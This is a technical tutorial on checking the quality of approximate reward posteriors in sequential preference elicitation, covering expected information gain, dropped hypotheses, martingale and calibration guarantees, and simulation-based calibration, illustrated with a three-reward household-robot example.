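# Diagnosing reward posterior quality during sequential preference elicitation

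## How a reward posterior chooses the next comparison

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. Often the questions are comparisons, in which an annotator looks at two options, such as two robot movements or two chatbot replies, and says which is better. From the answers, a system infers a reward function, which gives higher numbers to options the annotator likes more. Comparisons are useful when people struggle to give scores. For example, someone who cannot rate a hearing aid out of ten can usually say which of two settings sounds better. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Ryzhov, 2026) lists hearing aids, prosthetics, exoskeletons and computer-generated smoke as applications. Comparisons are also used to train the reward models behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Subspace Inference Enables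 Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes as the dominant way of aligning decision-making systems with human intentions.

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer has only two possible values and so carries at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, *APReL*, 2021). Many systems therefore choose each question using a reward posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given the answers so far. They pick the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about the reward function, update the posterior with the annotator's answer, and repeat.

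Almost every such system approximates the reward posterior, because the exact one is too hard to compute. A bad approximation can lead the system to use all its questions on the wrong things while reporting high confidence. Diagnosing the quality of a reward posterior means detecting a bad approximation before the questions run out.

### From an answer to a posterior

To learn from an answer, the system needs a response model: an assumed probability of each answer for any given reward function. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards of two options, it sets the probability that the annotator prefers $a$ to

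$$P(a \succ b \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(a)} + e^{\beta r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The annotator's choice depends on the two rewards only through their difference, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the annotator picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the annotator is equally likely to pick either option when the difference is zero, and picks the better one 90% of the time when the difference is 2.2 and 99% of the time when it is 4.6.

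Bayes' rule then turns the answer into a new posterior. Write $y_t$ for the answer to question $Q_t$, and $D_t$ for all the questions and answers up to that point:

$$p(r \mid D_t) \propto P(y_t \mid Q_t, r)\; p(r \mid D_{t-1})$$

The update multiplies each reward function's old probability by the probability that function assigned to the observed answer, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. For a short list of candidate reward functions, a pocket calculator can do this exactly.

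A common robotics model scores a movement by a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. The weights can take any value, so the possible reward functions can't be listed one by one, and the total in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over all possible weights, with no closed formula. A grid of 100 values per weight needs 10,000 points for two weights and $10^{20}$ for ten, so a grid is impractical for even a small neural network, which has thousands of parameters.

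A convenient starting distribution helps only briefly. Suppose the system begins with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions fully described by a mean and a covariance. If annotators reported numerical scores with Gaussian noise, the posterior would remain a Gaussian process and its update would have an exact formula. Ryzhov points out that the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process after even a single comparison. Neural networks are also difficult because their posteriors can have many separate peaks, and a method that finds one may not detect the others.

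### The usual approximations

A system's approximate posterior is the distribution it computes in place of the exact reward posterior. Most approximate posteriors come from one of six methods.

- The Laplace approximation finds the most probable reward function and fits a Gaussian around it, narrow if the posterior falls away steeply from the peak and wide if it falls away gently. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, chose it for its speed over a more accurate rival, expectation propagation. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, says it works well for Bradley–Terry answers but tells readers to check that the posterior has a single peak.
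- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the reward functions, with acceptance rules that make it visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The visited points serve as samples, and a walk that is too short can miss a region altogether. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, speed the walk up by replacing the response model with a simpler function, which gives full marks to any reward function that agrees with the answer, however narrowly, so their samples come from a somewhat different posterior.
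- Weighted samples, or particles, are a set of candidate reward functions that the system reweights after every answer. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, use the method for expert judgements about causal graphs. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, they redraw the set in proportion to the weights and then apply small random edits, because redrawing alone only makes copies.
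- An ensemble is a handful of neural networks that start from different random parameters and train on the same answers. The system treats them as samples from the posterior. Training is expensive, so the handful is small, and Zhou and Biyik follow common practice in using five.
- Dropout trains one network while switching off a random part of it at each step. Switching off different parts at prediction time gives different predictions, which again stand in for samples. Researchers dispute how well they do so.
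- Kalman filtering keeps a Gaussian over the parameters and adjusts it using only the newest answer, after replacing the curved response model with a straight line near the current mean. It is fast, since it never goes back to old answers. Zhou and Biyik make it practical for neural networks by filtering in a space of 200 dimensions instead of the full parameter space.

A Gaussian approximation around one peak of the posterior cannot represent a second peak, and a fixed set of samples cannot represent anything outside the set. Both can leave a dropped hypothesis, which is a reward function that the exact posterior still allows but that the approximation gives zero probability, in the case of samples, or almost zero, in the case of a Gaussian.

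### Scoring a question by expected information gain

Most of the systems above choose questions by expected information gain (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that the model predicts from asking. For a question $Q$ with answer $y$ and past data $D$,

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(y \mid Q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid D)}\big[H(y \mid Q, r)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. An answer that is "left" with probability $p$ has entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.469 bits at $p = 0.9$ and zero when the answer is certain.

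The first term, the predictive entropy, measures uncertainty about the annotator's answer. The second, the average conditional entropy, measures how much uncertainty would remain on average if the reward function were known. A question scores high when its answer is hard to predict because the candidate reward functions each predict an answer confidently but disagree on which one.

Without the second term, the system could favour questions the user can't reliably answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) examines an earlier rule, volume removal, that in effect looks for answers the system can't predict. In the paper's example, a robot learning how fast to move asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The system can't predict the answer, but the user can't feel the difference either. The paper also proves that a pair of identical options gets the best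 possible score under volume removal. The same pair scores zero under EIG because the two terms cancel.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) give other, equivalent forms of EIG in their review, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*. One is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior, which is closer to what the name suggests. The form above is easier to compute because it needs only the entropies of a two-valued answer, whereas the posterior may cover thousands of parameters.

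In practice the system draws $M$ reward functions from its posterior, computes the probability $p_m$ of "left" under each, and takes

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(Q) = h\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

This rearranges the estimator in *Asking Easy Questions*. If the samples are weighted, each sample's weight replaces $1/M$. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses posterior samples in this way to choose between pairs of robot trajectories. In the simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), the learner draws a random pool of candidate pairs instead of searching over every possible pair, scores each candidate with MCMC samples, and asks about the best-scoring pair.

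As $M$ grows, the estimate converges to the EIG under the distribution the samples come from. If that distribution is wrong, increasing $M$ makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error the distribution causes.

Choosing the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so systems pick the best single next question. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that this method still yields at least $1-\epsilon$ of the ideal sequence's information if the system asks $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. Their theorem ignores sampling error and so assumes that the system has its exact posterior, which is the assumption most in doubt here.

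### How a wrong posterior protects itself from correction

If the questions were random, a bad posterior would make bad predictions but would not affect which answers were collected. The annotator would eventually give an answer to which the posterior had assigned very low probability. EIG changes this because it uses the posterior to choose the questions, so the posterior also affects which answers are collected.

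Suppose the approximate posterior has dropped the correct reward function. A question scores well only if the remaining candidates disagree about the answer. There may be a question that would expose the error because the remaining candidates all predict one answer and the correct reward function predicts another. But that question has zero EIG because the remaining candidates agree, so the system skips it and chooses questions on which they differ. As those questions are answered, predicted gains shrink and the posterior narrows, just as they would if learning had gone well.

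A posterior that is too wide does less damage than one that is too narrow. It wastes questions on matters already settled, but the learner keeps asking, and the answers can correct the posterior. When the posterior is too narrow, the learner stops asking too early. *Action* makes a similar point about Thompson sampling, a method that acts on one random draw from the posterior: an overconfident posterior makes it stop exploring too early, and an underconfident one makes it waste rounds on poor options.

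Ryzhov proves that estimates can converge even when every posterior update is approximate and carries forward the errors of the last, and calls the result surprising. After each comparison, the method replaces the posterior with a Gaussian process of matching mean and covariance, then treats this replacement as exact when the next answer arrives. The proof relies on how the system picks its questions. It first proposes the pair with the largest expected gain, then randomises between this pair and others on the line between the two options. Comparing distant options reduces uncertainty fastest, while comparing close ones limits the accumulated error. The guarantee applies only to this update combined with a rule that deliberately does not always ask the top-scoring question. A typical system with an ensemble or a fixed set of samples uses neither this update nor this rule.

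### An example with three reward functions

In an example small enough to compute by hand, a household robot is learning how an annotator wants it to carry dishes. The three candidate reward functions are Speed, Smoothness and Quiet. Under each one, the annotator cares only about the named quality and picks the option that is better on it 90% of the time, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward difference of 2.2. The exact posterior at the start is 0.5 for Speed, 0.3 for Smoothness and 0.2 for Quiet. The annotator's actual reward function is Quiet.

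The robot can ask two questions, as often as it likes, and each answer is an independent draw from the response model.

- Question A shows a fast, jerky, noisy movement on the left and a slow, smooth, quiet one on the right.
- Question B shows a fast, smooth, noisy movement on the left and a slow, jerky, quiet one on the right.

| Probability of "left" | Speed | Smoothness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
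| Question A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Question B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Question A separates Speed from the other two. Only B can tell Smoothness from Quiet.

The approximation in this example reweights a fixed set of samples that contains no copy of Quiet. Five independent draws from the exact posterior would miss a candidate whose probability is 0.2 about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Without Quiet, the remaining probability rescales to 0.625 for Speed and 0.375 for Smoothness.

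Under the exact posterior, the overall probability of "left" on A is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Answers are 90% reliable under every candidate, so the average conditional entropy is 0.469 bits and the EIG of A is 0.531 bits. For B, the probability of "left" is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the predictive entropy is 0.827 bits and the EIG is 0.358 bits.

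Under the approximation, A gets "left" with probability 0.6 and has an EIG of 0.502 bits, close to the exact figure. B gets "left" with probability 0.9 under both surviving candidates, so its predictive and conditional entropies are both 0.469 bits and its EIG is zero.

Both systems therefore ask question A first. The annotator, who wants quiet, will answer "right" nine times in ten. The next table shows a run in which every answer to A is "right", with the probabilities in the order Speed, Smoothness, Quiet.

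| "Right" answers to A | Exact posterior | Exact EIG of A | Exact EIG of B | Approximate posterior | Approximate EIG of A | Approximate EIG of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.531 | 0.358 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.502 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100, 0.540, 0.360 | 0.211 | 0.495 | 0.156, 0.844, 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.012, 0.593, 0.395 | 0.030 | 0.511 | 0.020, 0.980, 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001, 0.599, 0.399 | 0.003 | 0.512 | 0.002, 0.998, 0 | 0.006 | 0 |

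Smoothness and Quiet predict the same answers to A, so answers to A cannot change the ratio of their probabilities, which stays at three to two. In the exact posterior, as Speed becomes less probable, most of the remaining uncertainty is between Smoothness and Quiet, and the value of B rises to about 0.51 bits. A system with the exact posterior switches to B after the first "right" answer to A. If the annotator also answers "right" to B, the probability of Quiet rises from 0.36 to 0.84.

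The approximate system keeps asking A. Its value for B is zero in every row and will stay zero even after a thousand answers, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a reward function with zero probability stays at zero. Even if someone forced the system to ask B, the answer would leave the posterior unchanged, because Speed and Smoothness give that answer the same probability.

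Giving Quiet a probability of zero is much worse here than giving it a small one. If the approximation had started Quiet at 0.001 (taking the 0.001 from Speed), then after three "right" answers to A, the calculated value of asking B would be about 0.007 bits, and that of asking A about 0.006. B would be the next question, and its answers could begin to provide evidence against Smoothness.

Under the stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2019, a system should stop asking when even the best question costs more than the information it is expected to provide. If a question costs the equivalent of 0.01 bits, the approximate system stops after three answers, with a probability of 0.998 on Smoothness. It then predicts that the annotator will choose the noisy movement in question B nine times out of ten, when the annotator would actually choose it one time in ten.

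### Approximation error and misspecification

The fault in the example is an approximation error, which means the approximate posterior differs from the exact one under the same response model and prior. Better computation fixes this kind of error. In the example, Quiet was among the candidates, the annotator followed the response model, and exact computation would have found the right answer.

Misspecification is a different problem, in which no reward function in the model, combined with the assumed response model, describes the annotator. The annotator might care only about something the reward functions can't represent, such as not frightening the cat, or might get tired and click "left" regardless of the options. Even the exact posterior is then a distribution over wrong descriptions, and a longer MCMC run will approximate that posterior more accurately without correcting the descriptions.

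A misspecified response model can lead to questions whose answers make its predictions worse. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that EIG uses the response model both to update beliefs and to predict answers. A wrong model can therefore favour questions that look highly informative but turn out not to be. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. Restricting the data to one part of the range does little harm to a model with the correct curved form, but it makes the straight line generalise much worse. In their simulations, active questioning caused more severe bias when misspecification was worse, and less when models assumed noisier observations. The pattern also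 held in a simulated preference-learning experiment. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, attribute part of the damage to the mismatch between the training questions and the cases that matter later, and part to a separate effect that they call error (de-)amplification.

Approximation error and misspecification can be impossible to tell apart from the probabilities, questions and updates alone. In the example, exact computation in a model without Quiet would also produce the approximate probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and every later question and update would be the same. If the designer's model included Quiet, the fault is approximation error and the remedy is a better sampler. If it didn't, the fault is misspecification and the remedy is a larger set of reward functions.

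## What probability theory guarantees about an exact posterior

Every exact posterior has two properties that we can use to check an approximate one. An exact posterior doesn't drift on average as answers arrive, and the annotator's answers occur about as often as it predicts. Both properties hold even when the system picks its own questions, but they are guaranteed only under the model's own probabilities, which limits how much they imply about a real annotator.

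### Why active selection does not bias the exact posterior

A pollster who picks which voters to interview can bias the result, and a system that picks its own questions might seem to have the same problem. It doesn't, as long as it picks them using only past data and computes the posterior exactly. Write $\pi(Q_t \mid D_{t-1})$ for the probability that the selection rule picks question $Q_t$ after the data so far. The joint probability of a reward function $r$ and a full record of $T$ questions and answers is

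$$p(r, D_T) = p(r)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(Q_t \mid D_{t-1})\; P(y_t \mid Q_t, r)$$

Dividing this by its total over all reward functions gives the posterior. The factors $\pi(Q_t \mid D_{t-1})$ don't contain $r$, so they cancel. The prior and the response probabilities remain, exactly as in the ordinary update.

The selection rule can even rely on a bad approximate posterior, because the system computes that approximation from past answers too, perhaps along with random numbers unrelated to the annotator. The three "right" answers that the robot received to question A after dropping Quiet are therefore still sound evidence, and anyone who restores Quiet and reuses them gets the exact posterior of 0.001, 0.599 and 0.399.

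The cancellation fails if the choice of question depends on the annotator's reward function in a way the data don't record. Suppose a technician has heard the annotator complain about noise and asks question B for that reason. The choice of B is then evidence for Quiet, which the ordinary update leaves out. Skipped questions cause the same problem if annotators with some reward functions skip more often than others.

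*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that, with unlimited data, a model's final predictions should not depend on how the system chose its questions, provided that the model is correct, the updates are exact and the questions densely cover the whole range of inputs. Any misspecification or error in the updates makes the predictions depend on that choice again.

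### The posterior does not drift on average

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value equals the present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The probability that an exact posterior gives to any reward function is also a martingale, if we take the expectation over the answers that the model predicts.

The proof takes one line. For a question $Q$, weight each possible new posterior by the predicted probability of the answer that leads to it:

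$$\sum_y P(y \mid Q, D)\,\frac{P(y \mid Q, r)\,p(r \mid D)}{P(y \mid Q, D)} = p(r \mid D)\sum_y P(y \mid Q, r) = p(r \mid D)$$

The predicted probability of the answer cancels, and the response probabilities sum to one. The argument holds for any question $Q$, whether it has the highest EIG or is chosen at random.

Question A in the running example shows this with numbers. Under the exact starting posterior, "left" and "right" each have probability 0.5.

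| | Speed | Smoothness | Quiet | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
| After "left" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.566 |
| After "right" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.343 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.954 |

Each answer moves the probabilities a long way, but the moves average to zero. The entropy, however, falls by 0.531 bits on average, which is the EIG of question A. So an exact learner can expect to become more certain, but it can't predict which reward function its probabilities will move toward. If it could, it should already have moved them in that direction.

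Forecasts of answers behave the same way because they are averages over the posterior. The probability of "left" on question B starts at 0.74. It rises to 0.868 after a "left" on A or falls to 0.612 after a "right", and those two values average to 0.74.

A martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability must, converges. *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026) uses this argument to show that, under an adaptive method, the expected posterior converges as data accumulate. The limit may still spread probability over several reward functions. If the robot simulates answers to question A forever, half of its simulated futures converge to all the probability on Speed, and the other half converge to 0.6 on Smoothness and 0.4 on Quiet. The average over both halves is still 0.5 on Speed, 0.3 on Smoothness and 0.2 on Quiet.

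When the data can identify the right answer, simulating future data from the model's own predictions recovers the posterior. This result goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) illustrate it in *Martingale posterior distributions* with ten measurements from a normal distribution with mean 2, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84. They then drew 1,000 more measurements from the model's predictions, updating after each one, and repeated this many times. Each run settled on its own value, and the spread of those values closely matched the exact posterior. In the household example, a robot that simulated long runs of both A and B would end on Speed in 50% of them, Smoothness in 30% and Quiet in 20%.

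Approximations can break the martingale property. For example, an ensemble retrained after each answer isn't guaranteed to satisfy it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, by having them generate missing data and then predict from it. In some settings the predictions drifted, especially over longer generated sequences. A model whose predictions change on average when it conditions on its own output is treating its guesses as new evidence. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found a milder failure in a network trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction. The spread of its predictions shrank slightly over the first few simulated steps and then held steady. A system can check for this kind of drift without the annotator's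 help, and tests that compare predicted with realised information gain build on this check.

### Estimated and true reductions in uncertainty

The martingale property averages over simulated answers, but a real annotator has only one reward function. If it is Quiet, the annotator says "left" on question A 10% of the time, not 50%. The average next posterior is then 0.18, 0.492 and 0.328, so Quiet gains probability on average. Under a correct response model, the expected probability of the annotator's actual reward function never falls after a question.

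The true expected drop in entropy also differs from the EIG, even though the posterior is exact and the response model is right. A "left" would reduce the entropy by 0.919 bits and a "right" by 0.143, so for this annotator the expected drop is $0.1 \times 0.919 + 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0.22$ bits. For an annotator who wants speed, it would be 0.84 bits. The EIG of 0.53 bits is the average of this expected drop over all three kinds of annotator, weighted by the posterior.

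Bickford Smith and colleagues describe such gaps in general terms. They define the true expected uncertainty reduction using the answers that the real process would produce and the update that the system would really perform. A system usually has to estimate this quantity in advance, and the estimate can go wrong through two mismatches:

- **Simulated answers.** The system draws future answers from its own model, which may give them different probabilities from the real annotator.
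- **Simulated update.** The system assumes a convenient update, usually exact Bayes, when working out how much an answer would teach it, but then performs a different one.

The gap between 0.22 and 0.53 comes entirely from the simulated answers, but an incomplete update can also cause a gap. Suppose an ensemble retrains too briefly and moves its probabilities only halfway to the exact new posterior. Its probabilities would be 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12 after "left" on A, and 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28 after "right". Even if the two answers were equally likely, the average drop in entropy would be 0.12 bits. The usual EIG formula would still give 0.53, because it assumes a full Bayesian update. This ensemble also satisfies the martingale property, since halving every change keeps the average change at zero, so an absence of drift doesn't show that the updates are right.

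Both mismatches tend to grow when the system plans several answers ahead. Even with ideal computation, the mismatch in simulated answers remains when data are scarce. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested two simple models, one for coin flips and one for normally distributed measurements, with exact posteriors after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The estimates still missed the true values, entirely because the models couldn't yet simulate future data accurately, and the errors shrank as observations accumulated. In these experiments, EIG was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters than of how far predictive uncertainty would eventually fall. This is one reason not to treat even a run of disappointing answers as proof of a bad approximation.

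### Dawid's calibration theorem

The other guarantee is that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, as Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and they update them by Bayes' rule. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

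In elicitation, let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator answers "left" to question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the system's probability of "left" just before the answer arrives. Choose any test set of questions, writing $\xi_i = 1$ for those that belong to it and $\xi_i = 0$ for the rest. If $n_k$ is the number chosen among the first $k$, the theorem says that

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \xi_i\,(y_i - q_i) \longrightarrow 0$$

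as $n_k$ grows, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. The average forecast and the actual frequency of "left" converge.

The only restriction is that whoever chooses the test set must decide whether to include each question before its answer arrives. They can use anything known by then. A test set might contain questions with forecasts near 0.9, questions involving noisy movements, or questions that follow a "right" answer. It can't contain only the questions the annotator answered "right", because the frequency of "left" among those is zero whatever the forecasts were. Deleting answers that look careless can break the rule in the same way.

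The proof rests on the martingale idea. Given the past, each error $y_i - q_i$ averages zero under the forecaster's distribution. Now divide the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and add them up as they arrive. The running total is a martingale. A single error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total can never exceed

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

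A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors converges to zero.

The proof doesn't require the events to be alike, independent, or fixed in advance. Dawid points out that the forecaster may choose each event as the sequence unfolds, for example by computing a new 75% interval for each day's temperature and forecasting that the temperature will fall inside it. Actively chosen questions have the same form, since the system uses past answers to pick $Q_i$, states its probability of "left", and then sees the answer. So an exact posterior should produce calibrated forecasts on the questions that EIG selects, and the difficulty of those questions can't explain miscalibration.

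But the theorem covers only the forecasts the system makes. The robot without Quiet keeps asking question A. Its forecast of "left" falls from 0.6 to 0.225 after one "right", to 0.116 after two and to 0.102 after three, then approaches 0.1. The annotator does say "left" 10% of the time, so the robot becomes calibrated on every question it asks. It never asks question B, where its forecast would be badly wrong.

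The result of a calibration check can depend on which questions are tested, even among those asked. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who assumes independent trials with an unknown constant rate, and so forecasts roughly the frequency seen so far. These forecasts will look calibrated overall on almost any sequence whose frequency converges. But if each outcome depends on the one before, checking only the trials that follow a 1 will reveal the miscalibration. For example, if an annotator tends to click the same side twice in a row, such forecasts would pass the overall check but fail this one.

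### Why the system must see each answer

Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the theorems on calibration in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* and found that this feedback is essential. A coherent forecaster who receives it always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster predicting a set of exchangeable events (ones whose order makes no difference to their joint probability) expects to be calibrated only if they consider the events independent.

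Suppose the robot has the exact starting posterior and sends the annotator 100 copies of question B in one batch. Each answer has a probability of 0.74 of being "left", but the total number of "left" answers will probably be near 90 or near 10. It will be about 90 if the annotator wants speed or smoothness, which has a probability of 0.8, and about 10 if the annotator wants quiet. The answers are independent given the reward function, but while it is unknown they are strongly correlated because they all depend on it. The standard deviation of the proportion of "left" answers is therefore 0.32, compared with 0.044 for 100 independent answers. A test that assumed independence would nearly always reject this exact posterior.

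If the robot had seen each answer before forecasting the next, its forecast would have moved quickly from 0.74 towards 0.9 or 0.1, and the long-run frequency would have matched its forecasts. Repeated small batches are an intermediate case. If a system sends ten questions at a time and updates between batches, Dawid's theorem applies to the sequence of first questions in each batch, to the sequence of second questions, and so on. Calibration over all the questions follows in the long run, but it can take many batches to show, and most annotators will have stopped answering by then.

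Answers that the system never uses in its updates have the same problem permanently, so held-out random comparisons need a correction for correlated errors. Harrison (1977) similarly argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never see any two events as independent, because a surprise on one forecast is a reason to doubt the others.

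Averaging over many annotators removes the difficulty. If the annotators' reward functions were drawn from the robot's starting distribution, 74% of all first answers to question B would be "left". Simulation-based calibration uses synthetic annotators whose reward functions are drawn from that distribution.

### Coherent but wrong

The guarantees so far hold under the model's own probabilities, so an approximation that is coherent but wrong also satisfies them. The robot without Quiet is an example. It gives "left" on A a probability of 0.6. Its probability for Speed would be 0.9375 after "left" and 0.15625 after "right", and the weighted average is 0.625, the same as its current probability for Speed. The robot is also certain to be calibrated under its own probabilities.

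Joseph Kadane made the point with a starker example in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Coherence requires beliefs to fit together, and Kadane did not think it had ever guaranteed more. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) concluded that long-run calibration with feedback can't justify preferring one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated.

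Dawid had drawn a more radical conclusion, losing some confidence in coherence as a universal ideal. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one must give that possibility a probability of zero. Suppose that 80% of the temperatures over a long period turn out higher than the forecaster's medians. The coherent distribution already takes account of everything seen so far, so the forecaster must still give the next temperature a 50% chance of exceeding its median, which Dawid found hard to accept.

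No prior is calibrated whatever happens, as Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). Suppose the real probability of each event depends on its forecast $x$, and is $x + 0.5$ when $x$ is at most 0.5 and $1 - x$ when $x$ is higher. Events forecast at 0.3 then happen 80% of the time, and events forecast at 0.9 happen 10% of the time. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) strengthened a related result by Mark Schervish and showed that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated are rare in a topological sense.

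These results rule out a guarantee against every possible sequence of answers. They seem less worrying in practice, since an annotator doesn't usually see the system's forecasts, let alone try to defeat them. A coherent forecaster also gives the sequences Belot calls "rare" a total probability of one, so "rare" here doesn't mean improbable. An elicitation system needs a model that describes the annotator. Dawid shows that if the model includes the true process, and the prior leaves out no part of the model, then under weak conditions the forecasts will be calibrated in fact as well as in expectation. Dropping a hypothesis violates the condition on the prior, and misspecifying the model violates the condition that it include the true process.

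Some critics rejected calibration itself as the standard. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, argued that limiting frequencies have no bearing on the probability of any particular event, and proposed a definition under which every coherent opinion is well calibrated. That definition may be defensible as philosophy, but it can't help identify a bad posterior, because every coherent posterior meets it. Seidenfeld made the more practical objection that scoring forecasters on calibration over a short run rewards hedging. If a system shows its two options in random order, it can forecast 0.5 for "left" every time and be perfectly calibrated without learning anything about the annotator. A calibration check therefore needs to be paired with a measure that rewards informative forecasts.

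Adjusting the forecasts afterwards is not a general remedy either. If events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time, a correction curve would turn every 90% into 70%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) show in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* that no such curve can work if the numbers obey the laws of probability both before and after the correction. For example, if five networks in an ensemble have a probability of 0.2 each, their corrected probabilities must still add up to one, so the curve must leave 0.2 unchanged. Any two networks together have a probability of 0.4, so the curve must leave 0.4 unchanged too, and finer divisions fix the other values in the same way. A correction can still work if it depends on the event as well as the number, for example by lowering forecasts of rain and raising forecasts of dry weather.

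Dawid's answer suits elicitation well. Dawid argues that the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, because people use such a system only tentatively and modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. The engineer therefore doesn't have to share the certainty built into the robot's model. Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a similar position in machine learning, arguing that a model's uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust it, so evaluation needs some outside source of truth.

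Kadane asked what finite run of events should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since in principle no finite run constrains a long-run limit. The question is serious for a system that may ask only a few dozen questions. Dawid proposed choosing in advance an event that the model considers nearly impossible, such as very poor calibration over a long stretch, and doubting the model if that event happens. He admitted that no clear logical principles govern the details, and that a model revised this way is not guaranteed to do better.

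Even so, a short run can be decisive if it contains the right questions. Suppose someone makes the robot without Quiet ask question B ten times. Both of its remaining candidates give "left" a probability of 0.9, so the robot's probability of hearing "left" at most once is about nine in a billion. An annotator who wants quiet would produce that result 74% of the time. After the same three "right" answers to A, the exact posterior would give that result a probability of 29%. However, the request to ask B has to come from outside the selection rule, because the rule scores B at zero.

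## Simulation-based calibration with synthetic annotators

A real annotator's reward function is unknown, so the reward posterior can't be checked against it. A synthetic annotator avoids this problem because it is a simulated person whose reward function the tester chooses and whose answers follow the response model. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) runs the elicitation system on many synthetic annotators and checks where each known reward function falls among draws from the resulting posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) presented the method as a test for any Bayesian software in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*.

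A run with a single synthetic annotator is weak evidence about whether a posterior is correct. An annotator who wants speed will still answer "right" to question A 10% of the time, and the exact posterior then gives Speed a probability of only 0.1. A tester who saw only that run might reject a correct posterior. Talts and colleagues therefore draw many known values from the prior, so that the test covers each value in proportion to its prior probability.

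### Running the loop on known rewards

This version is called prior SBC. For an elicitation system it has six steps:

1. Draw a reward function $r^*$ from the prior and give it to a synthetic annotator.
2. Start the system exactly as for a real person. Let its own selection rule choose each question, draw each answer from the response model under $r^*$, and update the approximate posterior.
3. Stop after $t$ questions.
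4. Take $L$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_L$ from the approximate posterior.
5. Choose a test quantity $f$, which turns a reward function into a single number, and count the draws that score lower than the known reward. This count is the rank of $r^*$.
6. Repeat with $N$ annotators and test whether the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to $L$.

$$\text{rank} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[f(r_l) < f(r^*)\big]$$

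The ranks should be uniform because, given the answers, $r^*$ is a draw from the exact posterior. If the other $L$ draws come from it too, nothing distinguishes $r^*$ from them, so $r^*$ is equally likely to have any of the $L+1$ ranks.

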